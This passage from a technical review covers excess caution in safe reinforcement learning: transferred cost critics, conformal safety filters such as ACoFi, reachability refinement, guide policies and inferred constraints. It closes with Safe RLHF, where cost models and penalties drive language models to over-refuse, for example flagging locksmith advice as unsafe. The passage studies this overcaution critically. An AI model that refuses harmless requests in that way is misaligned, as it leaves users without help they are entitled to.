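The clearest cost spike in the published results occurred in CarRun after pretraining with BEAR-lag. After 100 updates, the agent with pre-alignment and adaptive PID control had a cost of 60.0, three times the limit, compared with 38.1 for the ordinary warm start. By the end of training, its cost was within the limit, while the warm start's was not. In BallCircle, an agent that began with a better offline policy slightly exceeded the limit both after 100 updates, with a cost of 20.5, and at the end of training, with a cost of 20.9.

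Correcting the cost critic can still be worthwhile over a whole training run. Chen and colleagues compared the total cost each method incurred before reaching a given reward, and Marvel's was the lowest. In BallCircle and CarCircle, Marvel came close to its best performance within 20 updates, which left little time for violations to add up. Total cost is what matters in a simulator, but a physical robot might not survive the first few high-cost episodes.

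The corrected critics are least reliable where the agent is about to explore. Without CPQ's penalty, their estimates for unfamiliar actions depend on how the network generalises from familiar ones. A policy that maximises predicted reward will tend to select actions whose reward the critic overestimates, and the old data can't correct the error. In CarRun, the cost critic's correlation from random starts was 0.13, so its predictions there were only slightly better than guesses, and the agent could learn which unfamiliar actions were safe only by trying them.

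## Adjusting safety estimates while the agent runs

Re-estimating critics on old data corrects them once, before the agent starts the target task. A safety filter can also adjust during operation by checking its predictions against each new observation. Most of the filters below let a task policy act until its next action looks too dangerous, then hand control to a backup policy trained only for safety. They score safety instead of cost, so higher values are safer, and a negative value means the state is in the backward reachable tube.

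### Conformal inference

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into a margin. For a miss rate of 20%, the margin is the error size that only 20% of past errors exceeded. If old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next error stays within the margin with a probability of at least 80%. A robot's successive states are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, therefore changes the permitted miss rate after every step:

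αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, λ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) tested a target miss rate of 0.2 with a step size of 0.05, where a miss is an error larger than the margin. If αₜ is 0.2, a miss lowers it to 0.16, and the next margin covers 84% of past errors instead of 80%. A hit raises αₜ by only 0.01, so four hits cancel one miss and the long-run miss rate settles at 20%. In theory, the actual rate over 1,000 steps stays within about 1.7 percentage points of the target.

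### ACoFi

Huriot and colleagues' method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), applies this update to a learned safety critic. The critic predicts the safety value of an action. After the robot acts, ACoFi recomputes that value from the state the robot reached. The error is the amount by which the prediction was too high, or zero otherwise. The task policy keeps control only if its next action scores above the usual threshold plus the margin.

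For example, with a threshold of 0.1 and a margin of 0.3, an action needs a value of about 0.4, so the agent can take one valued at 0.5. If recent misses raise the margin to 0.45, the same action no longer qualifies and the backup policy takes over. Five misses in a row bring αₜ from 0.2 to zero, which makes the margin infinite and forces a switch to the backup policy. It can take 81 hits in a row to force the margin back to zero.

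ACoFi guarantees that, in the long run, the learned safety value falls below the method's predicted lower bound on at most a fraction α of steps. This guarantee does not extend to collisions.

In a simple steering task with random disturbances to speed and steering, ACoFi used the backup policy on 4.2% of steps, compared with 3.0% for a fixed threshold. Every agent reached all its goals. The harder test was CarGoal2, a navigation task in which the robot's only input was camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

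| Filter | Steps with a negative safety value | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The agent reached 80% fewer goals with the fixed filter, and ACoFi made it safer but recovered few of those goals. Some of that loss may have been necessary, but the table doesn't show how much, because the unsafe steps were counted using the same critic that triggered the interventions.

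ACoFi cannot correct a critic that is too pessimistic. Its error score is zero whenever an action turns out safer than predicted, so the margin can shrink to zero but never become negative. Huriot and colleagues also suggest reusing the adapted margin in later tasks with the same source of error. If the later task is easier, as when a robot moves from a wet floor to a dry one, the margin becomes another transferred component that is too strict.

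### Checking predictions against observations

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) retested ACoFi on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps, and the car hit an obstacle. The critic had learned from a world model, a network that predicts the next state, whose training data did not include the slippery zone. ACoFi used the same critic for the prediction and the recomputed value, so the two could agree while both were wrong.

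Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the state that the world model predicted and the state inferred from the next camera image. Conformal inference converts these distances into a radius, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the prediction. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit can be loose. With the settings for their physical robot, the limit is 45% of steps plus a term that shrinks over time, and it holds with 75% probability.

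Cao and Bansal counted failures and unfinished tasks separately, which helps distinguish danger from excess caution. In one simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. UNISafe, an earlier filter that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images, but it often stalled the arm. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate under these disturbances, although its unfinished tasks increased too. They then made 480 runs on a physical arm that threw a tomato into a bin. With delayed camera images, their filter rescued twice as many throws that would otherwise have failed as the best competing filter did.

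This filter can also only add caution. The set it searches always includes the original prediction, so the lowest value in the set is never above the original.

A safety filter can improve safety while intervening less often. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a conformal filter for adaptive cruise control in 2,400 simulated episodes. With this filter, the car kept the required following gap throughout 94.3% of episodes, compared with 74.4% for a filter based on a single vehicle model. The conformal filter changed the policy's action on 6.63% of steps, compared with 8.11% for the other filter, though its average correction was slightly larger. Adaptation itself may have contributed little, since in a separate comparison a tuned fixed margin kept 162 of 180 episodes safe and the adaptive margin kept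 158 safe.

### Changing the constraint at run time

A filter can also be too strict because the target task forbids something different. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must keep objects out of one area of a table and later has to collect them there. The user specifies the constraint by giving the filter an image of the outcome to avoid, and the critic estimates how close the robot would come to that outcome under the safest policy. During training, randomly chosen images from the robot's data serve as constraints, so a new image requires no retraining.

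Conformal calibration sets how closely a state must resemble the image to count as a failure. It uses pairs of images that people have labelled as similar to pick a threshold that recognises a new similar pair with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee covers the similarity measure, not the safety value, which also depends on predictions of how the robot will move.

In a simulated driving task with 50 constraint images, the filter wrongly rejected 3.4% of safe states and accepted 8.2% of unsafe ones. (These figures assume that "positive" means safe in the study's results, the only reading that fits its precision and recall.) The researchers then recalibrated the same critic for a failure radius of 0.3 metres instead of 0.5. The filter then rejected 1.4% of safe states, and the car's average closest approach fell from 0.57 to 0.38 metres, but the filter accepted 14.5% of the states that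 were unsafe under the smaller radius.

Agrawal and colleagues had a physical robot arm replay 30 sweeping motions that pushed objects toward a forbidden area. With the filter, fewer than 2% of states violated the distance threshold. The main results don't include an intervention rate, so it is hard to tell from them how much useful sweeping the filter prevented.

Specifying the constraint with a new image can allow the agent into an area that was forbidden in the source task, but only if the image resembles the world model's training data. Changing the image doesn't update the learned dynamics, so a robot with better brakes would still keep the old stopping distance from whatever the new image marks as forbidden.

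### When the safe set grows or shrinks

When the dynamics change, the set of safe states must be recalculated. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes that enlarge the truly safe set, such as stronger motors, weaker wind or fewer obstacles, from changes that shrink it.

In the earlier braking example, a robot whose brakes improve can safely keep using the old, over-cautious safety function while the estimated stopping distance is lowered from 9 m to 3 m. If its brakes get worse instead, and the distance it needs rises from 3 m to 9 m, the robot may already be too close to the wall to stop when the change occurs.

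Tonkens and colleagues start from the old function h, which is non-negative in states it considers safe. Let ℓ be a function that is negative only in the failure set, and let G be the fastest rate at which the robot can raise h against the worst disturbance. With a time step Δ, the refining update is

h ← min(ℓ, h + Δ·G)

This can raise or lower h, so the safe set can grow. The contracting update can only lower h:

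h ← h + Δ·min(0, G)

If the robot can stay inside the old safe set indefinitely, it can also stay inside the refined set after every iteration. But refining may add more unsafe states if the old set already contains some. One version of the algorithm therefore shrinks the set after a harmful change until the robot can stay inside what is left, and only then refines it. Shrinking the set never causes more unsafe states to be labelled safe, but it cannot help a robot that is already in a state where failure is unavoidable.

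A faster algorithm, HJ-Patch, only shrinks the safe set, so it leaves the excess caution in place when conditions improve. Full refinement can remove caution, but it doesn't guarantee that the final safe set is as large as possible. In a simulation with two obstacles, the refined function was more cautious than one computed from scratch.

Most of the numerical evidence concerns shrinking safe sets. A quadcopter that updated its safety function avoided a hidden obstacle in all ten flights, while one without updates hit it every time. When a fan blew across a narrow passage, the quadcopter with updates got through in nine of ten flights and the one without updates in none. The evidence for growing safe sets is more qualitative. In simulation, a quadcopter enlarged its safe set as its camera revealed free space and flew over an obstacle, while one using a filter with a fixed backup manoeuvre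 got stuck. Tonkens and colleagues used simulated sensors and known dynamics, and their systems had at most four state variables.

### Inferring the dynamics from recent transitions

If no accurate model of the new dynamics is available, the agent may be able to infer one. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, predict the next state as a weighted sum:

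predicted next state = Σ bᵢ gᵢ(s, a)

The functions gᵢ are neural networks that stay fixed after pretraining. The agent fits the weights bᵢ to recent transitions by least squares and gives them to both the policy and the safety filter, called a shield. If the robot starts to slide further than expected, the weights change, which changes the predictions for every action.

When the robot is near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and subtracts a conformal margin from the predicted clearance. It then picks at random from the few safest actions that pass the safety check, or takes the safest one if none pass. This rule adds some caution beyond the margin, because it ranks acceptable actions by clearance and ignores their reward.

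Assuming that the margin is reliable, the average rate of costly steps is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin and ε̄ is the long-run share of steps on which no action passes. The experiments set δ to 0.02. If some action always passes, the bound is 2%, but if none passes on a tenth of steps, it rises to 11.8%.

The simulated robots trained with values for gravity, friction, mass and other properties between 0.3 and 1.7, then faced more obstacles and values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 in testing. The shield, combined with a training penalty on costly actions, had one of the best balances of return and cost across the tasks. Two competing methods had low costs but also low returns even though they received the true hidden values as input, so accurate information about the dynamics is not enough to prevent over-conservatism.

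The shield ran its full safety check on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task. On these steps the robot was close enough to an obstacle to need checking, but the shield did not necessarily override the policy.

### Releasing an action that the filter always blocks

Calibrating a filter's margin cannot unblock an action that the filter never allows. ACoFi and the filter by Cao and Bansal only add caution, and even a version that could reduce it would have no data on what happens after a blocked action. Online conformal methods typically assume that the true outcome becomes known at every step, as *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out. A filter observes only the outcome of the action the robot took, which is also why overestimated costs persist. It can therefore meet its 20% target exactly even if every action it blocks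 is safe.

Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, studied an agent that sees the result of only the option it chose. The adaptive update still keeps the average success rate on target, whatever the sequence of results. But to find the most efficient way to reach that target, their algorithm has to try every option whose results it does not already know. A robot trying options this way could crash, whereas a failed trial in their setting is just one unsuccessful choice.

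Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, consider the case where ordinary decisions give no feedback. Their algorithm asks for the correct answer instead of making a prediction in a random share of rounds, about T^(−1/3) of a total of T. That is 10% of 1,000 rounds or 1% of a million. A robot could make such a query by testing the blocked action in a simulator. The theory assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, but a robot's actions affect which states it meets next.

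The alternative is to learn about the blocked action from another source. AnySafe uses the user's new image, and the work of Tonkens and colleagues uses a known model of the dynamics. The dynamics can also be inferred from actions that the filter already permits. Suppose a filter assumes a maximum deceleration of 2 m/s², but the robot slows at that rate when braking at only a third of full force. If deceleration is proportional to force, full braking gives 6 m/s², and the filter can cut the required stopping distance at 6 m/s from 9 m to 3 m before the robot has driven that close. The shield of Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues typically looks only one or two steps ahead, so it would need a longer horizon to do this.

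Zhou and colleagues' cruise-control filter loosens its constraints in a similar way. It starts with eight possible vehicle models and requires an action to be safe under all of them, then drops models that fit recent transitions poorly. In a test of 180 episodes, dropping models did not change the number of safe episodes.

Such inferences fail if the blocked action behaves differently from the permitted ones. Tyres that grip well under gentle braking may skid under full braking, and the robot would then need more than 3 m to stop. Reducing the distance in stages, and braking harder at each stage while there is still room to stop, would reveal the error before the robot relied on the 3 m estimate.

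## Source training that reduces excess caution after transfer

Developers can also change what they train in the source task before the transfer. A cautious forecast does less harm if the agent can learn to ignore it where it is wrong.

### Danger as an input to the policy

For each state, the steps-to-cost model of Mani and colleagues predicts a probability distribution over the number of steps until the agent enters an unsafe state. The policy receives this distribution as an extra input, much as the agent in Island Navigation received its distance from the water. The model does not restrict the agent's actions.

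After each episode, the algorithm labels every state with the number of actions the agent took from there before reaching an unsafe state. In the navigation tasks, the labels are capped at 80 steps and grouped into bins of four. States from an episode without any danger get the label 80. If the agent has passed through a state ten times, entering a hazard 18 steps later four times and avoiding danger the other six, the model should put 40% probability on the bin for 17 to 20 steps and 60% on the last bin.

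If an object is dangerous in the source task but harmless in the target, a mask based on the source task's forecast would block every approach to it. A policy that receives the forecast only as an input can approach the object, incur no cost, and learn to ignore the forecast there. The agent still needs a cost limit and a cost critic, but both can come from the target task.

The training data come from many recent policies, so the forecast depends less on any single policy than a cost critic does. The researchers discard the oldest data because very different behaviour is weak evidence about the current agent. They also tried two versions tied to the current policy. Predicting only the chance of failure gave no improvement, since the base algorithm's cost critic already contained that information. Predicting the full distribution from the current policy's episodes helped, but less than using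 data from many policies.

The base algorithm in these tests was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep every policy update within the cost limit. In PointGoal1, a navigation task, adding a steps-to-cost model trained from scratch raised the final return from 6.25 to 11.63. The cost per 100 steps of training fell from 1.61 to 1.49, so the higher return did not come from taking more risk.

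### From PointButton1 to PointGoal1

For the transfer test, Mani and colleagues trained the model in PointButton1, where a simulated robot must press the right button while avoiding wrong buttons, hazards and moving obstacles. In the target task, PointGoal1, the same robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The robot's distance sensor normally gives readings of different sizes in the two tasks, so the researchers merged them into one format that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

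With a new policy, the frozen model sped up learning and brought the agent within the cost limit sooner than CPO alone. But its final performance was lower than that of a model trained from scratch on PointGoal1, which the researchers attribute to the different distribution of costly states in the two tasks. Fine-tuning the transferred model closed this gap, and the agent still met the limit sooner than with a model trained from scratch. When the policy was also transferred from PointButton1, the frozen model again sped up learning, and fine-tuning improved both speed and safety.

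The final gap shows that the frozen forecast was less useful than a new one, but not whether it gave too many or too few warnings. The robot's dynamics also stayed the same. A forecast learned on a robot with weak brakes would reflect that robot's long stopping distance, and a policy for a robot with stronger brakes would have to learn to reinterpret it.

Changing the cost limit caused less trouble. The model predicts when a cost will occur, which doesn't depend on the limit, so its labels stay valid when the limit changes. In tests with several limits other than the source task's limit of 10, agents with a transferred policy and a frozen steps-to-cost model learned faster than agents with a transferred policy alone.

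The model's stated weakness is that it can miss danger far ahead. If a robot enters a long one-way track that ends in a hazard, failure may already be inevitable, which puts the entrance in the backward reachable tube. With a horizon of 80 steps, an entrance 100 steps from the hazard looks as safe as open floor, so the agent is not cautious enough. A longer horizon would help, but in a driving task the benefit levelled off at about 50 steps.

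### A cautious guide for a new policy

In guided safe exploration (SaGui), Yang and colleagues transfer a policy, called the guide, but no critic or multiplier. A new policy, the student, learns the target task with its own critics and multiplier, so it does not start with cost estimates inflated by the source task.

The guide trains in a source task that has costs but no goal, which lets it serve students with different goals. Standing still would solve such a task perfectly, so the guide also receives a bonus for the distance the robot moves at each step. For comparison, a second guide received a bonus only for acting randomly. Both were safe, but the second covered less ground, and its students needed more interactions to find good policies.

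The student's reward includes a term for imitating the guide:

r(s, a) + β log π_guide(a|s)

β is the student's own Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the guide chooses one action half the time and another 1% of the time. The second action needs about 7.8 more reward when β = 2, but only 0.4 more when β = 0.1. As the student becomes safe and β falls, the student can take actions that the guide would avoid. In tests, students learned more slowly when the weight on imitation was fixed or fell on a preset schedule.

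The guide also acts as a rescuer. The student controls each episode until the first cost, after which the guide takes over until the end. This lets the student explore but cannot prevent the first cost. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the guide's expected cost is at most 5, the total can reach 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. A guide trained to exactly the target's limit could therefore let the combined agent slightly exceed it.

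The guide and the student both need to contribute data. Data collection was safe when only the guide controlled the robot, but the student did not learn a safe optimal policy. A student that controlled the robot alone reached a final policy similar to SaGui's but exceeded the limit early in training.

Yang and colleagues compared SaGui with other methods in three navigation tasks, with ten runs each. Only SaGui and a method with access to an expert policy for the target task stayed safe throughout training. Pretraining on the movement bonus and then continuing with the same networks did not make agents safer, and sometimes they did worse. The problem was clearest in the agent that kept its old reward critic, which fits the evidence from BallCircle.

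### Preparing the guide for unknown dynamics

SaGui's guarantee requires the source and target to have the same safety-relevant dynamics. Zubia and colleagues relax this requirement by disturbing the guide's actions during source training. The robot executes

(1 − α) × (guide's action) + α × (disturbance)

where the disturbance is either random noise or the action of an adversary that tries to maximise cost. A guide that stays safe despite these disturbances should also tolerate a robot that responds differently to its commands. The researchers tested a bonus for random behaviour as a third method.

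Their theorem has four conditions:

- Both tasks have the same actions.
- A mapping turns target states into source states and removes only information that does not affect cost. In the experiments, it removes the readings that locate the goal.
- The possible target dynamics differ from one another by a bounded amount, and the mapping keeps them bounded.
- The source's cost limit is no higher than the target's.

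Under these conditions, there is a distance δ such that if a policy is safe in the source task under all dynamics within δ of the source dynamics, it is also safe under every possible version of the target dynamics.

To prove this, the researchers express each possible version of the target dynamics in terms of source states and let δ be the largest distance between any version and the source dynamics. Every version then lies within the range for which the policy is safe. The mapping leaves expected costs unchanged and the target's cost limit is no stricter than the source's, so the policy remains safe after transfer.

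Developers cannot use the theorem to choose the amount of disturbance, because they would need to know the target dynamics to calculate δ, and a formula that connects α to δ exists only in special cases. If δ is too large, there may be no policy that is safe over the whole range.

The range can also include dynamics much worse than any in the target task. Suppose we measure distance by the difference in braking. The source robot brakes at 6 m/s², and the target robot could brake at anything from 6 to 10 m/s². Then δ is 4, and the theorem requires a guide that is safe at every braking rate from 2 to 10 m/s². When moving at 6 m/s, such a guide must start braking 9 m from a wall, although the target robot never needs more than 3 m. The theorem's condition is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary.

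A guide that does nothing would often meet the theorem's condition, but the student would not learn anything from it. Zubia and colleagues note that a less cautious guide may even lower the total cost if the student learns sooner, so they keep the bonus for movement when they train the guide.

### How disturbance size affected safety and learning

The researchers tested each guide under 64 combinations of mass and friction. The table gives the worst and average costs for guides trained with random noise.

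| Noise α | One hazard (limit 5): worst / average | Five hazards (limit 8): worst / average | Eight hazards and eight vases (limit 25): worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 / 316.7 | 862.6 / 268.6 | 536.9 / 89.3 |
| 0.06 | 843.2 / 221.5 | 353.3 / 41.2 | 635.0 / 130.6 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 / 438.1 | 842.8 / 179.2 | 89.7 / 34.2 |
| 0.17 | 780.8 / 150.5 | 692.8 / 110.4 | 725.0 / 95.8 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 / 0.2 | 91.3 / 21.5 | 286.2 / 126.5 |
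| 0.29 | 3.2 / 0.1 | 95.7 / 18.1 | 859.0 / 168.2 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 / 11.5 | 271.6 / 58.6 | 833.6 / 190.1 |

With one hazard, guides trained with noise of 0.23 or 0.29 stayed within the limit under all 64 combinations. With five hazards, the same noise levels greatly reduced cost, but even the average stayed above the limit. In the hardest task, average costs were higher with these noise levels than without noise.

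As Zubia and colleagues acknowledge, these differences cannot establish a best value of α because they come from a single batch of guides. Chance has a large effect. In the one-hazard task, the first guide trained without disturbance had a worst cost of 805.1, while a second, trained as the baseline for the randomness bonus, had a worst cost of 147.4.

More disturbance did not visibly make the guides stand still. Return here measures movement, and most guides had similar returns under the source dynamics. The exceptions were guides with a large bonus for randomness, which failed to learn a proper policy.

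A guide that was safe on its own did not always keep its student safe. The one-hazard guide with noise of 0.29 had a worst cost of only 3.2 when it acted alone. But under the least favourable dynamics, a student with a randomised policy had almost three times the first-epoch cost of one learning from scratch. With the second undisturbed guide, the corresponding cost was about 45% higher than from scratch. This may be because the guide takes over only after the student incurs a cost, and a guide that rarely enters hazards may have little practice in leaving them.

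The researchers trained students fully in the five-hazard task, with 1.5 times the source mass and half the source friction. The guide trained with noise of 0.29 made data collection safe almost from the start, and its student began with a much higher return than a student with an ordinary SaGui guide. Robustness therefore did not reduce reward in this test, but the target dynamics were particularly difficult. Excess caution would be more likely in a target task with easier dynamics than the source, but the researchers did not run the same comparison on such a task.

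### Separating the constraint from the task

An inferred constraint can also carry over part of the source task's goal. If every demonstration moves a tray to the right, an algorithm may infer a penalty for moving left. If the target task's goal is on the left, that penalty discourages safe and necessary actions.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to remove this part in four steps:

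1. Infer a total reward r that explains the demonstrations.
2. Choose features that describe the task, such as the tray's position and goal. Among rewards that use only these features, find the task reward r_p whose policy is closest to the policy for r.
3. Treat the remainder, r_c = r − r_p, as the constraint, with −r_c as the cost.
4. In the target task, train a new policy on the new reward and this cost. The limit for each step is the highest cost of any demonstrated step.

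Step 2 assigns as much of the behaviour as possible to the task, so the constraint has to explain only the rest. Step 4 ensures that the constraint permits every demonstrated action in the state where it occurred. Both steps reduce the risk of forbidding too much, but the result depends on the chosen features. If the features omit part of the task, that part can end up in the constraint, and if they are too broad, the task reward can absorb part of the constraint, which then becomes too loose.

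In the main test, a simulated tray had to carry an object without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The researchers used 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested the constraint in 6,000 environments with three types of object. Their method succeeded in up to 89.1% of tests and beat the next best method, from Malik, Anwar and colleagues, by as much as 72% with new objects. The Malik and Anwar method had transferred well from Ant to other robots, but here it often failed to reach the goal, and in two other tasks it mainly broke the constraint.

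A separate test supports the explanation that the competing methods' constraints contained parts of the task. In 100 simple reaching environments, those constraints were strongly correlated with the true task reward, while the constraint inferred by Jang and colleagues had almost no correlation with it. The researchers also transferred a constraint from a bar to a T-shaped object on a physical robot arm.

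The new objects moved differently on the tray, so the tests included some change in dynamics. But the tilt limit was the same for all objects, and the method has no step that separates the failure set from the backward reachable tube. If the demonstrator avoids high speeds because a tall object would tip over, the remainder could include a speed penalty that would be unnecessary for a flat object.

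Keeping the cost separate from the reward also lets the target task set its own multiplier. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit cost functions with a correction added directly to the reward. Suppose a correction of −5 stops an agent from taking a forbidden shortcut worth 4. If the shortcut is worth 10 in the target task, that correction is too small. Explicit costs require more data, though. The paper's bound on the number of samples is larger for them by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², ignoring other terms, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

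### Intersecting constraints from several robots

Qadri and colleagues propose removing the source dynamics from a constraint by collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, inferring a constraint from each set and taking the minimum. The result forbids a state only if all the inferred constraints forbid it. They argue that this intersection of backward reachable tubes would approximate the failure set.

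The intersected constraint can still be too cautious for a target robot that brakes harder than every source robot. At 6 m/s, source robots that brake at 2, 4 and 6 m/s² have tubes that extend 9 m, 4.5 m and 3 m from a wall. The intersection is the third robot's 3 m tube, so the demonstrations from the other two robots add nothing. A target robot that brakes at 12 m/s² needs only 1.5 m, so the constraint would make it stop too early.

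The same happens whenever the tubes are nested, as Qadri and colleagues assume in their transfer analysis. The intersection is then the tube of the most agile robot, which equals the failure set only if that robot can avoid failure from every state outside the set.

Intersection is more useful when the robots have different strengths. In the earlier narrow-post example, only the robot with weak brakes and quick steering can avoid a collision. When a wide wall is 5 m ahead, only the robot with strong brakes can, because the other can neither stop in time nor steer around it. Each robot's tube contains a state that the other's does not, so the intersection is smaller than both. Developers would therefore gain more from varied robots than from many robots that differ only in their brakes.

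The intersection of learned constraints forbids a state only when all of them do, so it wrongly forbids fewer safe states but wrongly allows more dangerous ones. Suppose each of three constraints wrongly forbids a safe state with probability 20% and wrongly allows a dangerous one with probability 5%. If the errors are independent, the intersection forbids the safe state only 0.8% of the time but allows the dangerous one about 14% of the time. A safe region that no demonstrator visited would still be forbidden, because all three constraints would share the error.

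Qadri and colleagues suggest the intersection as future work, and nobody appears to have tested it. Yue and colleagues describe transferring inferred constraints to new environments as largely unexplored. They point to one method that learns a safe policy across a predefined set of slightly different dynamics, but learning such a policy is not the same as recovering the failure set.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a closely related problem for rewards, in which several experts share one unknown reward but act under different dynamics. The aim is to find a single reward under which all of them act almost optimally. This approach uses the dynamics to interpret each expert's behaviour, which an intersection does not, so a less agile expert can still add information.

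The braking example suggests that the same idea could work for constraints. If developers know that the demonstrator brakes at 2 m/s², they can calculate that it needs 9 m to stop from 6 m/s. Subtracting that distance from the forbidden zone gives the wall's position using data from that robot alone. They can then add the 3 m that a target robot braking at 6 m/s² needs. The separate safety modules in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* contain the braking data for this last step. For robots with more complicated dynamics, developers would have to infer the failure set from an imperfect tube, and several failure sets could fit the same demonstrations.

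## Cost models and penalties in language-model training

Developers also use cost estimates and multipliers to train language models. An over-conservative chatbot refuses harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Many studies have documented over-refusal after safety training, but few have tested whether a cost model or a multiplier causes it.

### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with a high predicted reward. A single preference mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Crowdworkers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14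 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. *Safe RLHF* used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to train a cost model.

The cost model gives each answer a score C. If annotators judged answer 1 more harmful than answer 2, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term teaches the ranking. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, so σ(C) is roughly the predicted probability of a harmful label. A score of 0 means about 50%, and a score of −3 about 5%.

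Training maximises average reward while keeping average cost below a limit d. The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C̄ − d)

where C̄ is a running average of the cost scores. Compared with the standard update, this rule lowers a high multiplier much faster. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 1 below the limit, a multiplier of 10 falls to 6.7 in one update, instead of 9.96. But a low multiplier recovers slowly. If cost is 1 above the limit, a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.1004, instead of 0.14. Under this rule, an inherited multiplier would cause more lasting trouble if it were too low.

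Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, in three rounds, restarting the multiplier λ at 1, 0.5 and 1 rather than carrying it over. In each round, crowdworkers judged new answers from the current model, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers and tightened the limit from 0 to −3. They kept the policy between rounds but retrained the cost model on its recent behaviour, which is similar to re-estimating a cost critic with target-task data.

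After three rounds, the share of answers that crowdworkers considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful than Alpaca-7B, its starting point, so the extra caution did not cause a net loss of helpfulness, though another safe policy might have been more helpful still. The main results do not measure refusals of harmless prompts.

### Adjusted and fixed penalties

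To test the adjusted multiplier, Dai and colleagues replaced it with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still improved the model less than the adjusted multiplier did. Because only the penalty varied, this is good evidence that too high a penalty makes a language model less helpful. They measured results by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to Alpaca-7B's, which does not show how much of the lost helpfulness came from refusals.

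A well-chosen fixed penalty might still do as well as an adjusted one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, analysed training that also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. They showed that the best policy under a cost limit is then the best policy for one particular fixed multiplier, provided that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. Adjusting λ must therefore help either by finding that value, which may lie between the seven that Dai and colleagues tried, or by changing the penalty during training.

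### How the setting differs from robot control

Safe RLHF assigns one cost to the whole answer, at its last token (a word or part of a word), whereas a robot can incur a cost at every step. An error in the cost model therefore enters once per answer and has less chance to compound. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the setting to continuing interactions, where costs can again add up.

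The dynamics are also simpler when a model writes a single answer, because each token is added to the text in the same way in every task. They don't change between tasks as they would for a robot given better brakes. A transferred cost model is more likely to fail because the requests or the standards of harm have changed. When the model uses tools, the dynamics can vary again, because the same command can have different effects on different computer systems.

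Language models also have no physical failure set. A sensor can record a collision, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF study agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time, so one person can find an answer over-cautious when another finds it suitably careful. Finally, a chatbot can refuse almost any request with little risk, but a robot approaching a wall at speed may have no equally safe way to do nothing.

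### Changing only the cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, the model marked advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. On 1,000 test examples from the Safe RLHF data, it flagged 422 of 466 safe answers. A new classifier trained on the same data flagged 22, but it missed 8 of the 534 unsafe answers, while the cost model missed none.

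These figures imply an accuracy of 57.8% for the older cost model, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 84.5% and 95.6% in the original study. A different cutoff or version of the model could explain the gap. Dai and colleagues also tried taking costs from a safety classifier and found that this improved harmlessness much less than their own cost model did.

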